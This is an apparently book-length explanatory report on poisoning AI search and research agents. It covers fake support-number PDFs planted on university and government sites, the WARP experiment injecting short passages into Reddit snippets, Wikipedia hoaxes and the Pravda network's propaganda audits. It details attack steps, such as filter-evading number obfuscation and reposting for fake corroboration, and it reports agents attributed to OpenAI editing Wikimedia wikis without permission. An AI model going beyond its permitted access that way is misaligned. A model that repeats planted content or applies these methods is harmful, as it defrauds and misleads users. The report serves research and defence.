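In July 2025, the security company ZeroFox connected these scams to AI answers in *SEO Poisoning Is Abusing LLMs*. SEO, or search engine optimisation, means getting pages to rank highly in search results. ZeroFox's analysts searched Bing for a travel company's contact details, and one of the first results was a PDF on a University of Michigan file-sharing drive. The drive held dozens of similar PDFs about companies in several industries, all shared within the previous 24 hours. The analysts also found false contact details on the sites of five other universities and the Pennsylvania Gaming Control Board.

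To check whether AI tools were picking up the fake support numbers, ZeroFox took one from a PDF on a University of Texas site and found that Google's AI presented it as a legitimate contact. ZeroFox reports the same result with other numbers and brands, but doesn't say how many it tried or how often it got a different result.

The company rated the matter "low" in criticality, but in its marketing piece *SEO Poisoning*, Bullock called the same findings "a trust crisis unfolding in real time" and invited readers to book a product demonstration.

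### Scam airline numbers in Perplexity and Google

In December 2025, Aurascape, which sells security products for companies that use AI, reported a similar campaign against airline customers. Its researchers asked an AI assistant, which Gizmodo identifies as Perplexity, for the official Emirates reservations number. The assistant presented a scam call centre's number as the official one. It gave the same number when asked about booking a British Airways flight.

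Google's AI Overviews gave several false phone numbers for Emirates, along with booking instructions. According to Frank on Fraud's *AI Search Poisoning*, the answer cited ten sources, some of which appeared to be government and university sites.

Aurascape said it believed this was the first real campaign of its kind, although ZeroFox had described a similar one five months earlier. In several of Aurascape's tests, the assistants gave the correct number even though they also drew on pages that contained scam numbers. The company treats this as a sign that the problem will get worse, but it also shows that a model can read a false number and still give the right one.

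Graphika found the same method in scams aimed at users of Apple Pay, Venmo and Cash App. Scammers had planted PDFs on 14 websites they had probably broken into, including local government and university sites. In one case, an AI Overview gave Apple Pay users a scam number. Some targets were already trying to report a fraud, so they were in a hurry and expected somebody to ask about their account.

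### Dark Sourcery

The largest campaign became public in September 2026. Researchers at Vigilance Security named it Dark Sourcery and built a system to detect it. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) reports that the system had found active attacks on 374 well-known brands, mainly airlines, travel platforms and banks. Thousands of new posts were appearing every day on government sites, academic sites and social networks. Scammers put emojis and unusual characters into the phone numbers to get past filters, but AI systems could still read the numbers.

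Scammers targeted the 374 brands, but Globes doesn't report how many of them AI systems gave out false numbers for, or how often. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские эксперты* (2026), a Russian-language account, states more cautiously that ChatGPT, Gemini and AI Overviews may give out false numbers "in some cases".

Most of the affected companies the researchers contacted said the problem wasn't theirs to fix because nobody had breached their systems. Google replied that its programme for rewarding vulnerability reports didn't cover misleading AI answers. OpenAI closed the report because it couldn't reproduce the answers.

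### How a university file becomes an airline's phone number

The scammer first needs to place a file at an official address. Many institutions have web forms that let students, applicants or members of the public attach documents. If a form requires no login and saves attachments at a public address, a scammer can publish a file through it without breaking into the site. Aurascape and Graphika instead describe compromised sites, often running the publishing software WordPress. An intruder can add pages or files without changing existing ones, so the site's staff may not notice.

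Scammers write the document as a question a customer would ask, followed by a short answer with the fake number. This helps a retriever match it to the real question, as it did in the PoisonedRAG experiments. The document may also have little genuine text to compete with, because companies that prefer customers to use an app or a chat window don't always make their real number easy to find.

Search engines may take a long time to find a file that no page links to. According to ZeroFox, the scammers therefore repost the material on sites such as Goodreads and post long public lists of the files' addresses on Pastebin, a text-sharing site. The reposts also look like independent confirmation of the number.

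AI answers make an odd source harder to notice. In ordinary search results, someone looking for an airline's support number sees that the link leads to a gambling regulator or a department of education, and may wonder why. An AI answer shows the number first and the source only as a small link. If it cites ten pages, few readers will discover that all ten contain the same text.

### Victims and independent tests

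The best-documented victim is Alex Rivlin, who runs a real estate company in Las Vegas. In The Washington Post's *Google's AI pointed him to a customer service number* (2025), Rivlin describes searching Google for Royal Caribbean's phone number after failing to find it in the company's app, though Royal Caribbean says the number is there. He called the number highlighted in the AI Overview and agreed to pay $768 for a shuttle to a cruise ship. The person on the line knew the real prices and the pick-up points in Venice. Two bogus charges appeared the next day, and Rivlin cancelled the card and got them reversed.

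The Post's reporter and a search analyst then found that Google and ChatGPT gave the same number for other cruise lines, including Disney and Princess. This is better evidence than a vendor's screenshot that AI tools repeat scam numbers, but it is little evidence about official sites, since the Post explains that such scams typically work through posts on review sites and message boards. ZeroFox, Graphika and Aurascape's announcement describe no individual victims, and none of these accounts, including the Post's, traces a loss to a file on a government or university site.

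Estimates of the wider harm are weak. Gadget Review's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out Your Real Phone Number* reports a finding by the telecoms company Virgin Media O2 that millions of people in the UK have encountered fake support numbers through AI tools. Even if that is right, many of them may never have called the numbers.

The FBI has dealt with a different fraud that used AI answers. Dupré (2026), in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women*, reports the FBI's allegation that an Oregon man manipulated AI Overviews to pass as an American football player. He and a partner allegedly took $1.3 million from dozens of women. The FBI's connection to warnings about fake support numbers is less direct. The headline of iDrop News' *FBI Says 'Take a Beat' — And Don't Trust AI Search for Numbers* combines the FBI's advice with a warning about AI search, but the article's examples of false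 numbers in AI answers come from Aurascape.

Two companies have counted wrong answers instead of collecting examples. In *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time*, the marketing agency Seer Interactive says it put 178 questions about companies' phone numbers to seven AI systems. Only 64% of the numbers matched the company's customer-service page. But a mismatch is often harmless, because large companies have many numbers. The agency's own example is a hotel group whose various numbers may all be genuine. The figures are also slightly inconsistent, because the agency gives its least accurate system a score of 68%, above the overall 64%.

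The agency found that when a system cited a page for a phone number, the number was on that page 93% of the time. Wrong numbers therefore come mostly from the sources rather than from the model inventing them. Third-party sites made up 59% of all citations, and the public can post on many of them.

Another security vendor, Netcraft, gives a rate for outright fraud in *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* (2026), though for login pages instead of phone numbers. Netcraft collected 2,905 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about the login pages of large banks and shops, and found malicious links in 1.7% of them, or about 49.

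A rate that low would explain why some people fail to reproduce these attacks. Suppose an AI system gives a false number for an airline in 1.7% of its answers. An engineer who asks 20 times has a 71% chance (0.983²⁰) of never seeing it. But if 100,000 customers ask, about 1,700 will get the scammer's number. OpenAI's reason for closing the Dark Sourcery report is therefore poor. The researchers would have a stronger case if they published how often each question produced a false number.

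Gizmodo also tried to get a fake number after Aurascape's announcement and couldn't. Perplexity declined to give any number for Emirates, warned that numbers in search results and PDFs were often spam, and pointed to the airline's website. Perplexity may have fixed its answer to that question, or the reporter may have asked too few times.

### Whether the official address matters

ZeroFox asserts that models such as Gemini and Copilot score sources by domain and generally rate .gov and .edu addresses as more trustworthy. It offers no test of this. It reproduces an AI answer from Google but none from Copilot.

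The claim has some support in Google's spam policies, where Google says it generally presumes that a page, even a new one, matches the overall quality of the other pages on its domain. A scammer's PDF on a university site would initially benefit from that presumption, and Google's AI features rely on the same ranking systems. But the presumption is based on the quality of the particular domain, so a respected commercial site would help the scammer too. It also isn't evidence that the model trusts the page more after reading it.

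The scammers evidently think official sites are worth the effort, though free hosting would be reason enough to use them. They also post the same text in many other places, and this repetition could account for much of their success. eSecurity Planet's *GEO Poisoning Can Manipulate AI-Generated Answers* describes research by Lasso Security in which AI models often treated a repeated claim as credible even when the attacker controlled every site repeating it. Laboratory tests of source labels also suggest that repetition matters.

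To separate the two effects, researchers could invent several hundred companies and give each a harmless phone number that plays a recorded message. With a university's permission, they would put a random half of the documents listing these numbers on its site and the rest on an ordinary site. They would then post copies of half the documents in each group on forums and ask several AI systems for every company's number. The percentages below are made up to show how to read the results.

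| Where the document is | No forum copies | Forum copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary site | 10% of answers give the number | 50% |
| University site | 30% | 60% |

In this example, the university's address adds 20 points when there are no copies of the document and 10 when there are. The copies add 40 points on an ordinary site and 30 on the university's. The campaigns that ZeroFox and Aurascape describe all belong in the bottom right-hand cell, and that cell alone can't show how much the address contributes. The researchers should also record which pages each system retrieved, to show whether the address helps a page rank or makes the model more likely to repeat its contents.

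The percentages would be higher for invented companies than for a real airline, because invented companies have no genuine support number that could be given instead of the planted one. A second round could give each company its own website with a different number.

A cheaper test would use the scammers' own files. Researchers could ask AI systems the same question a hundred times before a university deletes a false PDF and a hundred times after search engines have dropped it, while the forum copies stay up. They would need to ask the same questions about brands whose files nobody had deleted, because answers also change for other reasons.

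### What publishers can do

The most reliable remedy is not to publish files uploaded by the public. A form for job applications or complaints can store attachments where only staff can open them. If the public needs to see uploads, the site can require a login and hold each file until an employee approves it. ZeroFox recommends authentication and checks that block automated uploads.

Publishers can also keep files out of search results. Google's *Prevent portions of your site from being abused by spam* (2021) lists file uploaders among the features spammers abuse. It advises marking new or untrusted material "noindex", which tells search engines not to list it. A university could remove the mark once it has checked the file. The mark won't stop a crawler that ignores it, and anyone with the link can still open the file.

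Putting user files on a separate domain would stop them from benefiting from the institution's reputation. A subdomain, such as a "files" address under the university's main one, is probably not separate enough. Search Engine Land's *Google adds FAQs on site reputation abuse policy* covers a related problem, in which outside advertisers use a respected site to rank higher. Google says that moving a penalised page to a subdomain of the same site doesn't solve that problem. Several of the addresses on ZeroFox's list were subdomains. An AI system whose allowlist covers everything ending in .gov would accept files on .gov subdomains, but it would reject a file on an unrelated domain.

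Monitoring takes little effort because the false files look out of place. A gambling regulator has little reason to publish an airline's reservations number, so a weekly search of its own site for "customer service" would probably find a false file. Google recommends automatic alerts for this purpose. Google's *Prevent user-generated spam on your site and platform* adds that site owners should watch for sudden jumps in traffic and for visitors from unexpected places. Dozens of PDFs arrived at the University of Michigan in a day, so a count of new files could have revealed the problem.

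Login requirements don't help if an intruder has taken over the server. The site then needs software updates and a search for anything else the intruder left behind. Deleting a file may not keep the false numbers out of AI answers, because Globes reports that AI systems still get them from cached copies, such as those on archive.org. Deletion does at least stop new visitors from finding the file on the official site, so Globes goes too far in calling individual takedowns futile.

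### Google's response to manipulated answers

Google changed its written policy in May 2026, after the BBC showed how easily one web page could alter AI answers. In February, BBC journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing an article on a personal website, claiming to be a champion hot-dog eater. The next day, ChatGPT and Google were repeating the claim. The site had no official standing and no genuine source contradicted the claim, so the claim was much easier to plant than a false number for a famous airline.

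On 15 May, Google extended its definition of spam to include "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search", as Search Engine Land found by comparing the old and new wording. Sites that break the rules may rank lower or disappear from results. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) reports that the update only confirmed that existing rules apply to AI answers. Those rules already covered spam files that users upload, pages added by hackers and false contact details for a business.

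Google told the BBC the same thing, calling the edit a clarification. The BBC article *Google's AI is being manipulated* reports that a week later, a search specialist used Germain's method to make Google generate praise for his skill at building sandcastles. Search consultant Lily Ray told the BBC that Google and ChatGPT now seem to leave out companies for suspected self-promotion. That would do little against support scams, in which the scammer pretends to be somebody else.

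Enforcement may take a while. PPC Land reports that Google announced its rule against exploiting another site's reputation in March 2024, began enforcing it manually two months later, and was still developing automatic detection in 2025. In the European Economic Area, Google can now treat a section of a site that breaks this rule as separate from the main domain, so that its pages gradually rank on their own merits. Treating every folder of public uploads this way would remove much of the benefit scammers get from an official address.

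Scammers reuse phone numbers, so search companies could also check for numbers listed under several rival companies. Aurascape found one number listed for both Emirates and British Airways, and the Post found one listed for several cruise lines. Such a number belongs to either a travel agency or a scammer, and an AI system shouldn't call it official in either case. The check would have to strip out emojis and unusual characters first.

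Ray told The Washington Post that Google should stop showing AI Overviews for business phone numbers. Ray and Mike Blumenthal, the analyst who helped the newspaper, also said that Google should take such numbers only from its databases of vetted business information. Those databases may need improving first. When Seer Interactive compared the numbers in AI answers with companies' Google business profiles, only 27% matched, possibly because many profiles list a head office instead of customer service. An airline's own website is a safer source for its support number than a university's website, even if the university is reputable.

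## Research agents that rely on a few editable pages

For some subjects, an attacker may need to post on only one site, unlike the scammers behind the fake support numbers, who posted the same text on many. Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech found that deep-research agents run many searches on a question but often get back the same few Reddit threads and YouTube videos. In simulations, adding about 13 words to one such page got a made-up product or service into 22% to 37% of the agents' reports.

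The PoisonedRAG experiments began with false passages already in a fixed collection. A research agent searches the live web, so an attacker has to find a page that anyone can write to and that the agent's searches already return.

### Why many searches return the same pages

Suppose someone asks an agent how to cancel Xfinity, Comcast's home internet service. The agent writes its own searches, perhaps about fees, phone numbers and returning equipment, and words them differently each time. An attacker can't predict the wording, but nearly all the searches will mention Xfinity and cancelling. The agent reads only the top results. A long Reddit thread of customer complaints about cancelling covers all of these topics, so it can rank well for most of the searches.

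Zhang and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that community discussions are popular on such topics and relevant to many phrasings. They measured the overlap but didn't test its cause. Their measure is recurrence, the share of questions on a topic for which an agent retrieves a given page:

recurrence = questions for which the agent retrieved the page ÷ all questions on the topic

A thread that an agent retrieves for 7 of 11 questions has a recurrence of 0.64. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions comparing a Roomba vacuum cleaner with a Dyson, a recurrence of 1. A high recurrence doesn't mean that the page influences the report, because the agent may cut the page for length or ignore it.

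Two of the three agents in the study, STORM and Co-STORM, repeatedly retrieved many of the same editable pages. Co-STORM retrieved 54 such pages for at least two questions on the same topic, and 37 of these also recurred in STORM, so a single comment could reach users of both. The two agents used the same search service, and agents with different search engines might share fewer pages.

The number of recurring editable pages varied widely by topic. STORM found 48 about cancelling Comcast services but only one about weight-loss supplements. The team thinks health authorities' websites may fill the results for supplements.

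### A simulated attack on three agents

The team named its attack WARP, for Web Agent Retrieval Poisoning, and tested it on three open-source systems: STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. In the study, these systems searched Google through a paid service and wrote their reports with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. GPT-4o mini is now old, but one-passage attacks on fixed collections still worked on GPT-5.5, so using a newer model wouldn't necessarily stop the attack.

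The agents answered 176 questions on 11 topics, including restaurants in Austin, antivirus software, dating apps and cryptocurrencies. The researchers chose topics where people value community advice and where manipulation could be profitable, so the results don't represent questions in general. GPT-5.1 produced 160 of the questions by rewording each of the other 16 ten times. It's less surprising for one page to turn up for 11 versions of "best brunch spots in Detroit" than for 11 different questions about Detroit.

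For each topic and agent, the attack had three steps:

1. Run the questions normally and note which editable page the agent retrieves most often.
2. Have a language model write a short passage recommending a made-up product, service or business.
3. Add the passage to that page's text whenever a search returns the page.

The researchers used software to alter search results before they reached the agent, without posting anything online. If a search didn't return the chosen page, the software changed nothing. In one test, they added a sentence praising a fictional restaurant, Sol Azteca, to a result from a Reddit forum about food in Austin. Co-STORM's report listed Sol Azteca among real restaurants as "highly recommended" and cited the thread.

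According to the paper, an attacker doesn't need to know how a user will phrase the question. The experiment supports this only in part. The prompt for the final version of each passage included 80% of the topic's questions, and the paper doesn't give separate results for the other 20%. The team also picked each page by looking at the agent's searches on the same questions. Anyone can do this with an open-source agent, but an attacker targeting a commercial one would have to guess from its citations or from ordinary searches.

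### From exposure to mention

The team counted an exposure when a search returned the altered page to the agent, and a mention when the final report named the made-up product. Because the names were invented, a report could hardly include one by accident, and no report did so without an exposure. The overall success rate is therefore a product of two probabilities:

Pr[mention] = Pr[exposure] × Pr[mention given exposure]

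For Co-STORM, this is 60.6% × 50.6% ≈ 30.7%. The table gives the results for about 13 words on one page per topic.

| Agent | Exposure | Mention given exposure | Mention, all reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The paper's abstract makes the attack sound more successful than the detailed results do. According to the abstract, 38–51% of the generated reports cited the attacker's content. In the detailed results, that range is the rate of mentions, not citations, and covers only reports in which the agent had received the altered page.

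Altering three pages per topic instead of one raised the overall rate to between 33% and 46%. Altering every page the agent retrieved from one forum, such as a subreddit (a Reddit community), gave 51% for STORM but only 20% for OmniThink, slightly less than altering a single page had.

Thirteen words can have this much effect partly because the agents saw little other text from each page. Reddit blocks simple automated requests for its threads, so the agents had to rely on the snippet of about 25 words shown with each search result. The planted words therefore made up about a third of what the agent read from that page. Another reason, according to Hal Triedman, one of the researchers, in 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, is that a short text is particularly convincing to a language model when it closely resembles the question. This fits Wan, Wallace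 and Klein's finding that relevance persuades models more than references do.

The snippets are also the least realistic part of the experiment. A search engine shows only some of the words in a thread, and it may well leave out a new comment at the bottom. The simulation put the planted words in the snippet every time, so an attacker who can only post a comment would probably do worse.

A second test avoids this problem. The researchers gave the agents whole Reddit threads, with a median length of about 1,000 words, and added a passage of about 130 words to the end of each altered thread. With three pages altered per topic, the made-up name appeared in 19% of Co-STORM's reports, 31% of STORM's and 18% of OmniThink's. These rates are a better guide to what a commenter could achieve against an agent that reads full pages. They may be a little low, since a comment that attracts votes can rise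 to the top of a thread.

The agents' designs explain some of the differences between them. Co-STORM adds every snippet it retrieves to its notes, so it cited the altered page whenever a search returned that page. OmniThink selects the three passages closest in meaning to each section of its report, which filters out some of the planted text.

The results also varied by subject. When Co-STORM received the altered page, it recommended the made-up brunch restaurant in 89% of reports. It mentioned the invented vacuum cleaner in only 14%, because the question asked which of two named products was better and left little room for a third. STORM never mentioned the made-up cryptocurrency, and the team suspects that models are less likely to treat an unknown coin as credible than an unknown towing service.

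These topic figures rest on few reports and can change a lot between runs. In the main experiment on cancelling Comcast, 13 words on one page led to a mention in 41% of Co-STORM's exposed reports. In a later test of text length on the same topic, 13 words led to a mention in 72%, eight words in only 15%, and 21 words in 100%. Length clearly matters for Co-STORM, but differences of a few points mean little.

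### Questions about unapproved supplements

After a draft of the paper became public, the team learned that moderators of Reddit's supplement forums were already fighting this kind of promotion. 404 Media reports that one of these forums, r/biohackers, banned discussion of peptides because sellers were flooding it with fake posts. (Peptides are short chains of amino acids, and many of those sold online have no medical approval.)

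A moderator of the forum described a subtler case. A user posted screenshots from a health app and asked for advice about cholesterol. After other people had replied, the user edited the post to add a link to the app. The moderator believes the app's makers were behind it. This is evidence that people try to promote products this way, but it doesn't show that any AI system recommended one as a result.

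To estimate the possible harm, the researchers collected 460 questions from posts on such forums, all about substances with little good evidence behind them. They ran the questions through Co-STORM, altering Reddit snippets to recommend a supplement that doesn't exist. The agent received the altered text for 99 questions (21.5%) and mentioned the fake supplement in 46 reports (10% of the total).

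Once the agent had the text, it was misled almost as often as before, with a mention in 46.5% of exposed reports compared with 50.6% in the main experiment. The overall rate was lower because the questions varied much more, so searches returned an altered page less often. Still, a 10% chance of being recommended a nonexistent drug is high for someone deciding what to inject.

In the main experiment, questions about ordinary muscle-building and weight-loss supplements had produced almost no exposures. The difference may arise because health agencies and hospitals publish plenty about common supplements but little about obscure peptides, so forum posts make up more of the available material on peptides.

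### Google's and OpenAI's research agents

The team put the same 176 questions to two commercial agents and counted the sources they cited. Google's Gemini Deep Research made 5,157 citations, of which 623 (12.1%) were to user-generated content, meaning pages that the public can write to. For OpenAI Deep Research, 3 of 748 citations (0.4%) were to such pages. Gemini also cited some pages repeatedly. It cited one YouTube video, about cancelling Xfinity, 19 times.

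On this evidence, Google's agent was much more exposed than OpenAI's. But an agent can read a page and use its content without citing it, so neither figure measures how much editable material the agents retrieved. The results could also differ for other questions. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work by Mochizuki and colleagues, which found that 7–30% of the sources cited by GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were easy for outsiders to change.

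The researchers did not attack the commercial agents because they couldn't alter search results on the companies' own servers and considered it unethical to publish false recommendations on the live web. 404 Media therefore overstates the findings when it says that the research shows how to manipulate the agents behind ChatGPT and Google's AI search. The study shows that Gemini cites the kind of page an attacker could edit, but it doesn't show how often Gemini would repeat the attacker's text.

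### Blocking editable sites

An agent can avoid poisoned Reddit threads if Reddit is filtered out of its search results. The team removed eight platforms, including Reddit, YouTube, Facebook and Wikipedia, from Co-STORM's search results and ran all 176 questions again. The agent used 10.2 sources per question instead of 12.5, and its reports shrank from 547 words to 514. It didn't search more to replace the missing sources.

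A grading model scored the reports from 1 to 5 for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth. With these sites blocked, the average fell from 4.30 to 4.26. Such a small drop is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that blocking the sites degrades the reports. The researchers say the score mostly reflects how well the underlying language model writes. They add that their other measure, of how varied the sources are, doesn't fully capture what is distinctive about informal first-hand accounts.

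They may be right, since a grading model is unlikely to notice that a report left out the one tip that gets a customer past Comcast's retention department. But measures that can't detect the damage can't show that it exists. People who have recently cancelled a service or eaten at many Austin restaurants could compare the two sets of reports without knowing which was which. Until someone does this, blocking looks worthwhile for medical and financial questions but riskier for restaurants, where customers' opinions are much of what a reader wants.

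A list of eight platforms also leaves gaps. Some of the team's unaltered reports on cancelling Xfinity cite the company's customer forum, which isn't on the list although customers can post there. The list also wouldn't cover a false PDF on a university's website.

### Detecting the planted text

Screening each page before the agent uses it would preserve more of the useful material. The researchers calculated that having a language model check every editable page would add 7–11% to the number of times an agent calls its model, while checking every search result would add 33–61%. They didn't measure how many planted passages such a check would catch, so they rejected it mainly because of the extra calls, but 7–11% is a small increase if the check works. It may not, since GPT-4o mini missed nearly all the tampered documents in the MIRAGE experiments, though those contained altered facts rather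 than recommendations.

The researchers tested perplexity filters, which had already failed against PoisonedRAG's fluent passages. In this study, a language model had written the planted passages in smooth promotional prose, so they were more predictable than real Reddit comments, which contain typos, slang and changes of subject. A filter set to remove unpredictable text would therefore discard genuine comments and keep the planted passages.

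Reversing the filter to remove text that is too fluent doesn't help much either. Given one planted and one genuine snippet, the best of the three detectors would pick out the planted one 67.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An operator who used it would lose many well-written comments.

The last defence was to check the finished report for signs of manipulation. For each successful attack, the team compared the poisoned report with a clean report on the same question. As a baseline, they compared clean reports on different questions within a topic. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, Co-STORM's poisoned reports scored 0.86 against their clean counterparts, while the baseline pairs scored 0.72. The researchers concluded that a poisoned report is at least as plausible as a clean one.

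The comparison was almost bound to come out this way, because two reports on the same question will usually resemble each other more than reports on different questions, whether or not one contains an advertisement. Two clean reports on the same question would be a better baseline. The main point is probably still right, because the attack changes only a sentence or two, which hardly affects the overall similarity. An operator who had both versions could learn more by listing the products each one names and checking any that appear in only one.

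### Reddit threads and Wikipedia articles

The paper often mentions Wikipedia alongside Reddit, but its evidence is mostly about Reddit, which supplied 54–71% of the editable pages the three agents retrieved. YouTube and Facebook supplied most of the rest. Wikipedia shares the remaining 6–9% with Instagram, TikTok, Medium and Quora. For STORM, these five sites together made up 8.6% of editable pages, and editable pages made up 18.7% of everything it retrieved. Wikipedia's share of STORM's results was therefore at most

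0.086 × 0.187 = 0.016, or 1.6%

The corresponding limit for each of the other agents is about 1.3%. The choice of questions explains much of this, since people rarely use an encyclopedia to find a place for brunch. In *Answer Bubbles*, which used different questions, OpenAI's search cited Wikipedia more than any other site.

The study also doesn't account for moderation. The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't measure how long a planted comment would last, because they posted nothing. If half of such comments disappeared before a search engine copied them, STORM's 31% in the full-thread test would fall to about 15%.

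Zhang told 404 Media that a planted restaurant tip is hard to tell from a real customer's, and that Reddit moderators can't forbid people to recommend restaurants. Reddit replied that it has been detecting manipulated content for 20 years and will ask suspicious automated accounts to verify that they are human. A restaurant tip would look out of place in almost any Wikipedia article, but a false statement written in the style of an encyclopedia would not.

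Such statements can last for years. According to Sixth Tone, an editor known as Zhemao wrote several million words of invented Russian history on Chinese Wikipedia over more than ten years, creating 206 articles and contributing to hundreds more. One described a long war between Moscow and the rival city of Tver over a silver mine that never existed. Zhemao mixed the inventions with real events, wrote in the dry style of an encyclopedia, and used at least four accounts to vouch for one another. The hoax came to light in 2022, and Chinese Wikipedia has since banned all four accounts.

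The figures on how quickly Wikipedia editors undo vandalism leave out cases like this. Any dump of Chinese Wikipedia made in those years would have contained whatever Zhemao had written by then, so the edits would not have needed careful timing. A research agent asked about the silver mine would probably have found little besides Zhemao's articles, which agreed with one another.

Zhemao wasn't trying to deceive AI systems. The case is famous because it is extreme, so it isn't evidence of how often false articles survive for years, and nobody can count the ones that editors haven't found.

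### OpenAI's agents on Wikimedia's sites

AI agents have begun to edit wikis as well as read them. On 5 October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation said that agents it believes OpenAI operated had edited its wikis without permission. Wikipedia allows automated editing if the operator discloses the bot and the community approves it, but nobody had asked for approval.

Almost all of the edits were tests in sandboxes, areas set aside for practice, and they did not plant false information in articles. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes the foundation as saying that the edits "were not published to pages with visibility to general readers". Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, describes them as edits to Wikipedia pages that "were not published", which could suggest that the agents had tried and failed to change articles.

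A few more serious edits changed the settings of a tool that helps editors create citations. The foundation thinks the agents wanted to use it to fetch data from other websites. Muncaster (2026), in *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms*, reports that the agents also tried and failed to misuse a note-taking tool in the same way. Their heavy traffic may have contributed to a partial outage of Wikimedia's data query service in May. The foundation found no evidence that the agents had compromised its systems or data.

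OpenAI thanked the foundation for its "detailed findings" and said the two were analysing the activity together, according to *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026), a Reuters story in Business Standard.

This was misuse of Wikimedia's services rather than data poisoning, but it bears on how well volunteers could cope with automated poisoning. The foundation began investigating only after reading reports of similar behaviour elsewhere, and it said the activity had been difficult to trace to its source. It warned that agents might make misleading edits at scale, which volunteer editors would have to find and undo. An agent could draft in a day as many false articles as the 206 that Zhemao took more than a decade to write by hand, though it would still have to get them past the editors.

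## State propaganda in Wikipedia citations, search results and training text

The Pravda network is a group of websites that has republished pro-Kremlin material in several languages since 2022. Wikipedia editors and chatbots have cited its pages. Researchers disagree about how often chatbots repeat its claims and whether its operators meant to influence AI systems.

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, counted 150 sites in the network, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). About 40 of them are in Russian and have names that refer to regions of Ukraine. The network writes almost nothing of its own and instead copies text from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Link by link* identifies pro-Russia Telegram channels as the main source.

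According to NewsGuard, the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day. Few people read them. SimilarWeb, a web analytics company, estimated that one of the English-language sites had 955 visitors a month, compared with 14.4 million for the website of RT, Russia's state broadcaster. Publishing so much for so few readers suggests that the articles are meant for another audience. The American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) argues that the network "appears" set up to flood language models, a tactic the group calls LLM grooming.

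### Pravda links on Wikipedia

DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* describes how the network's links spread. Working with the Finnish company CheckFirst, DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council think tank, found Pravda sites cited as sources in Wikipedia articles, chatbots' answers and user-written corrections on X.

The Pravda network copies articles from Russian outlets, which probably helps them get cited on Wikipedia. DFRLab's *Russia’s Pravda network in numbers* describes the network as a way around sanctions on prohibited content. A Wikipedia editor who can't open a banned Russian outlet, or knows that other editors would object to citing it, may find the same article at an unfamiliar address. Blocking the known addresses helps only for a while, because the network keeps adding new ones. The American Sunlight Project investigated 108 new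 domains and subdomains over several months.

A Pravda footnote makes an unsupported claim look sourced, and other editors will leave it alone unless they recognise the site. The cited sentence may still be true, since an editor may cite Pravda only for what a Russian official said.

### Why two audits got 33% and 5%

NewsGuard's *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. According to UNITED24 Media, the test used 15 false stories and three kinds of prompt, which would make 450 answers across the ten chatbots. The detailed results in Gizmodo's *Russia Is Grooming Global AI Models to Cite Propaganda Sources* fit that total and work out to 151 answers that repeated the claim, 82 that gave no response and 217 that debunked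 it.

For *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues put 13 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, four times each in Britain and Switzerland. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 linked to a Pravda site.

Three of the questions were about well-known claims, such as that NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, and no answer to them cited Pravda. The other ten were about obscure claims. Five of these came from NewsGuard, and five closely matched Pravda stories, including a story that the Pentagon runs 13 laboratories in Armenia. Alyukov and colleagues therefore attributed the Pravda citations to data voids, which are topics with so few reliable pages that a search returns whatever exists.

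Most of the questions in the second study were about obscure stories, as NewsGuard's were, so obscurity doesn't explain NewsGuard's higher rate. Scoring doesn't explain the gap either. Alyukov and colleagues say NewsGuard counted some answers as failures even though they flagged a claim as disinformation. But NewsGuard had a separate category for debunking, which held nearly half the answers, so this could affect only borderline cases. In Alyukov and colleagues' own study, about ten answers presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports". Counting all of those as failures would raise the rate from 5% to about 7%.

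That leaves three more likely explanations:

- **Wording.** Alyukov and colleagues asked neutral questions and requested sources. They say NewsGuard used prompts designed to get past safety filters. A chatbot can answer "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" with a simple no, but if a user asks for an article about the ban, it has to challenge the request.
- **Choice of chatbots.** ChatGPT and Gemini never cited Pravda in the second study, and Grok did so six times. Copilot therefore supplied the other 28 citations, all on the ten obscure questions. It had answered those 80 times, so it cited Pravda in 35% of them.
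- **Timing.** The second study took place on 22 April 2025, almost seven weeks after NewsGuard published. By then, NewsGuard's report and the news coverage of it had partly filled the void around those stories, and the companies had had time to respond.

Both results can be right, because chatbots may usually reject these stories when asked plainly and still repeat many of them when pressed. Neither figure measures how often an ordinary user encounters one of these stories, because few people ask about the topics tested, such as laboratories in Armenia.

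The 5% rate is also less precise than 416 answers would suggest, because repeated answers to the same question mostly agreed. A different set of 13 questions could have produced quite a different rate. Pravda may not have caused most of the false answers, since 14 of the 21 came from Gemini, which never cited the network.

Data voids and grooming can overlap, because a propagandist can create a void by inventing an event, much as the bixonimania hoax created one by inventing a disease. Alyukov and colleagues treat the two as competing explanations. They acknowledge that a campaign could target voids, but think Pravda doesn't, because it copies pro-Kremlin material on every subject, whether or not Western media cover it. Their argument about the network's strategy is reasonable, but copying everything would still fill some voids by accident.

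### Tests from 2026

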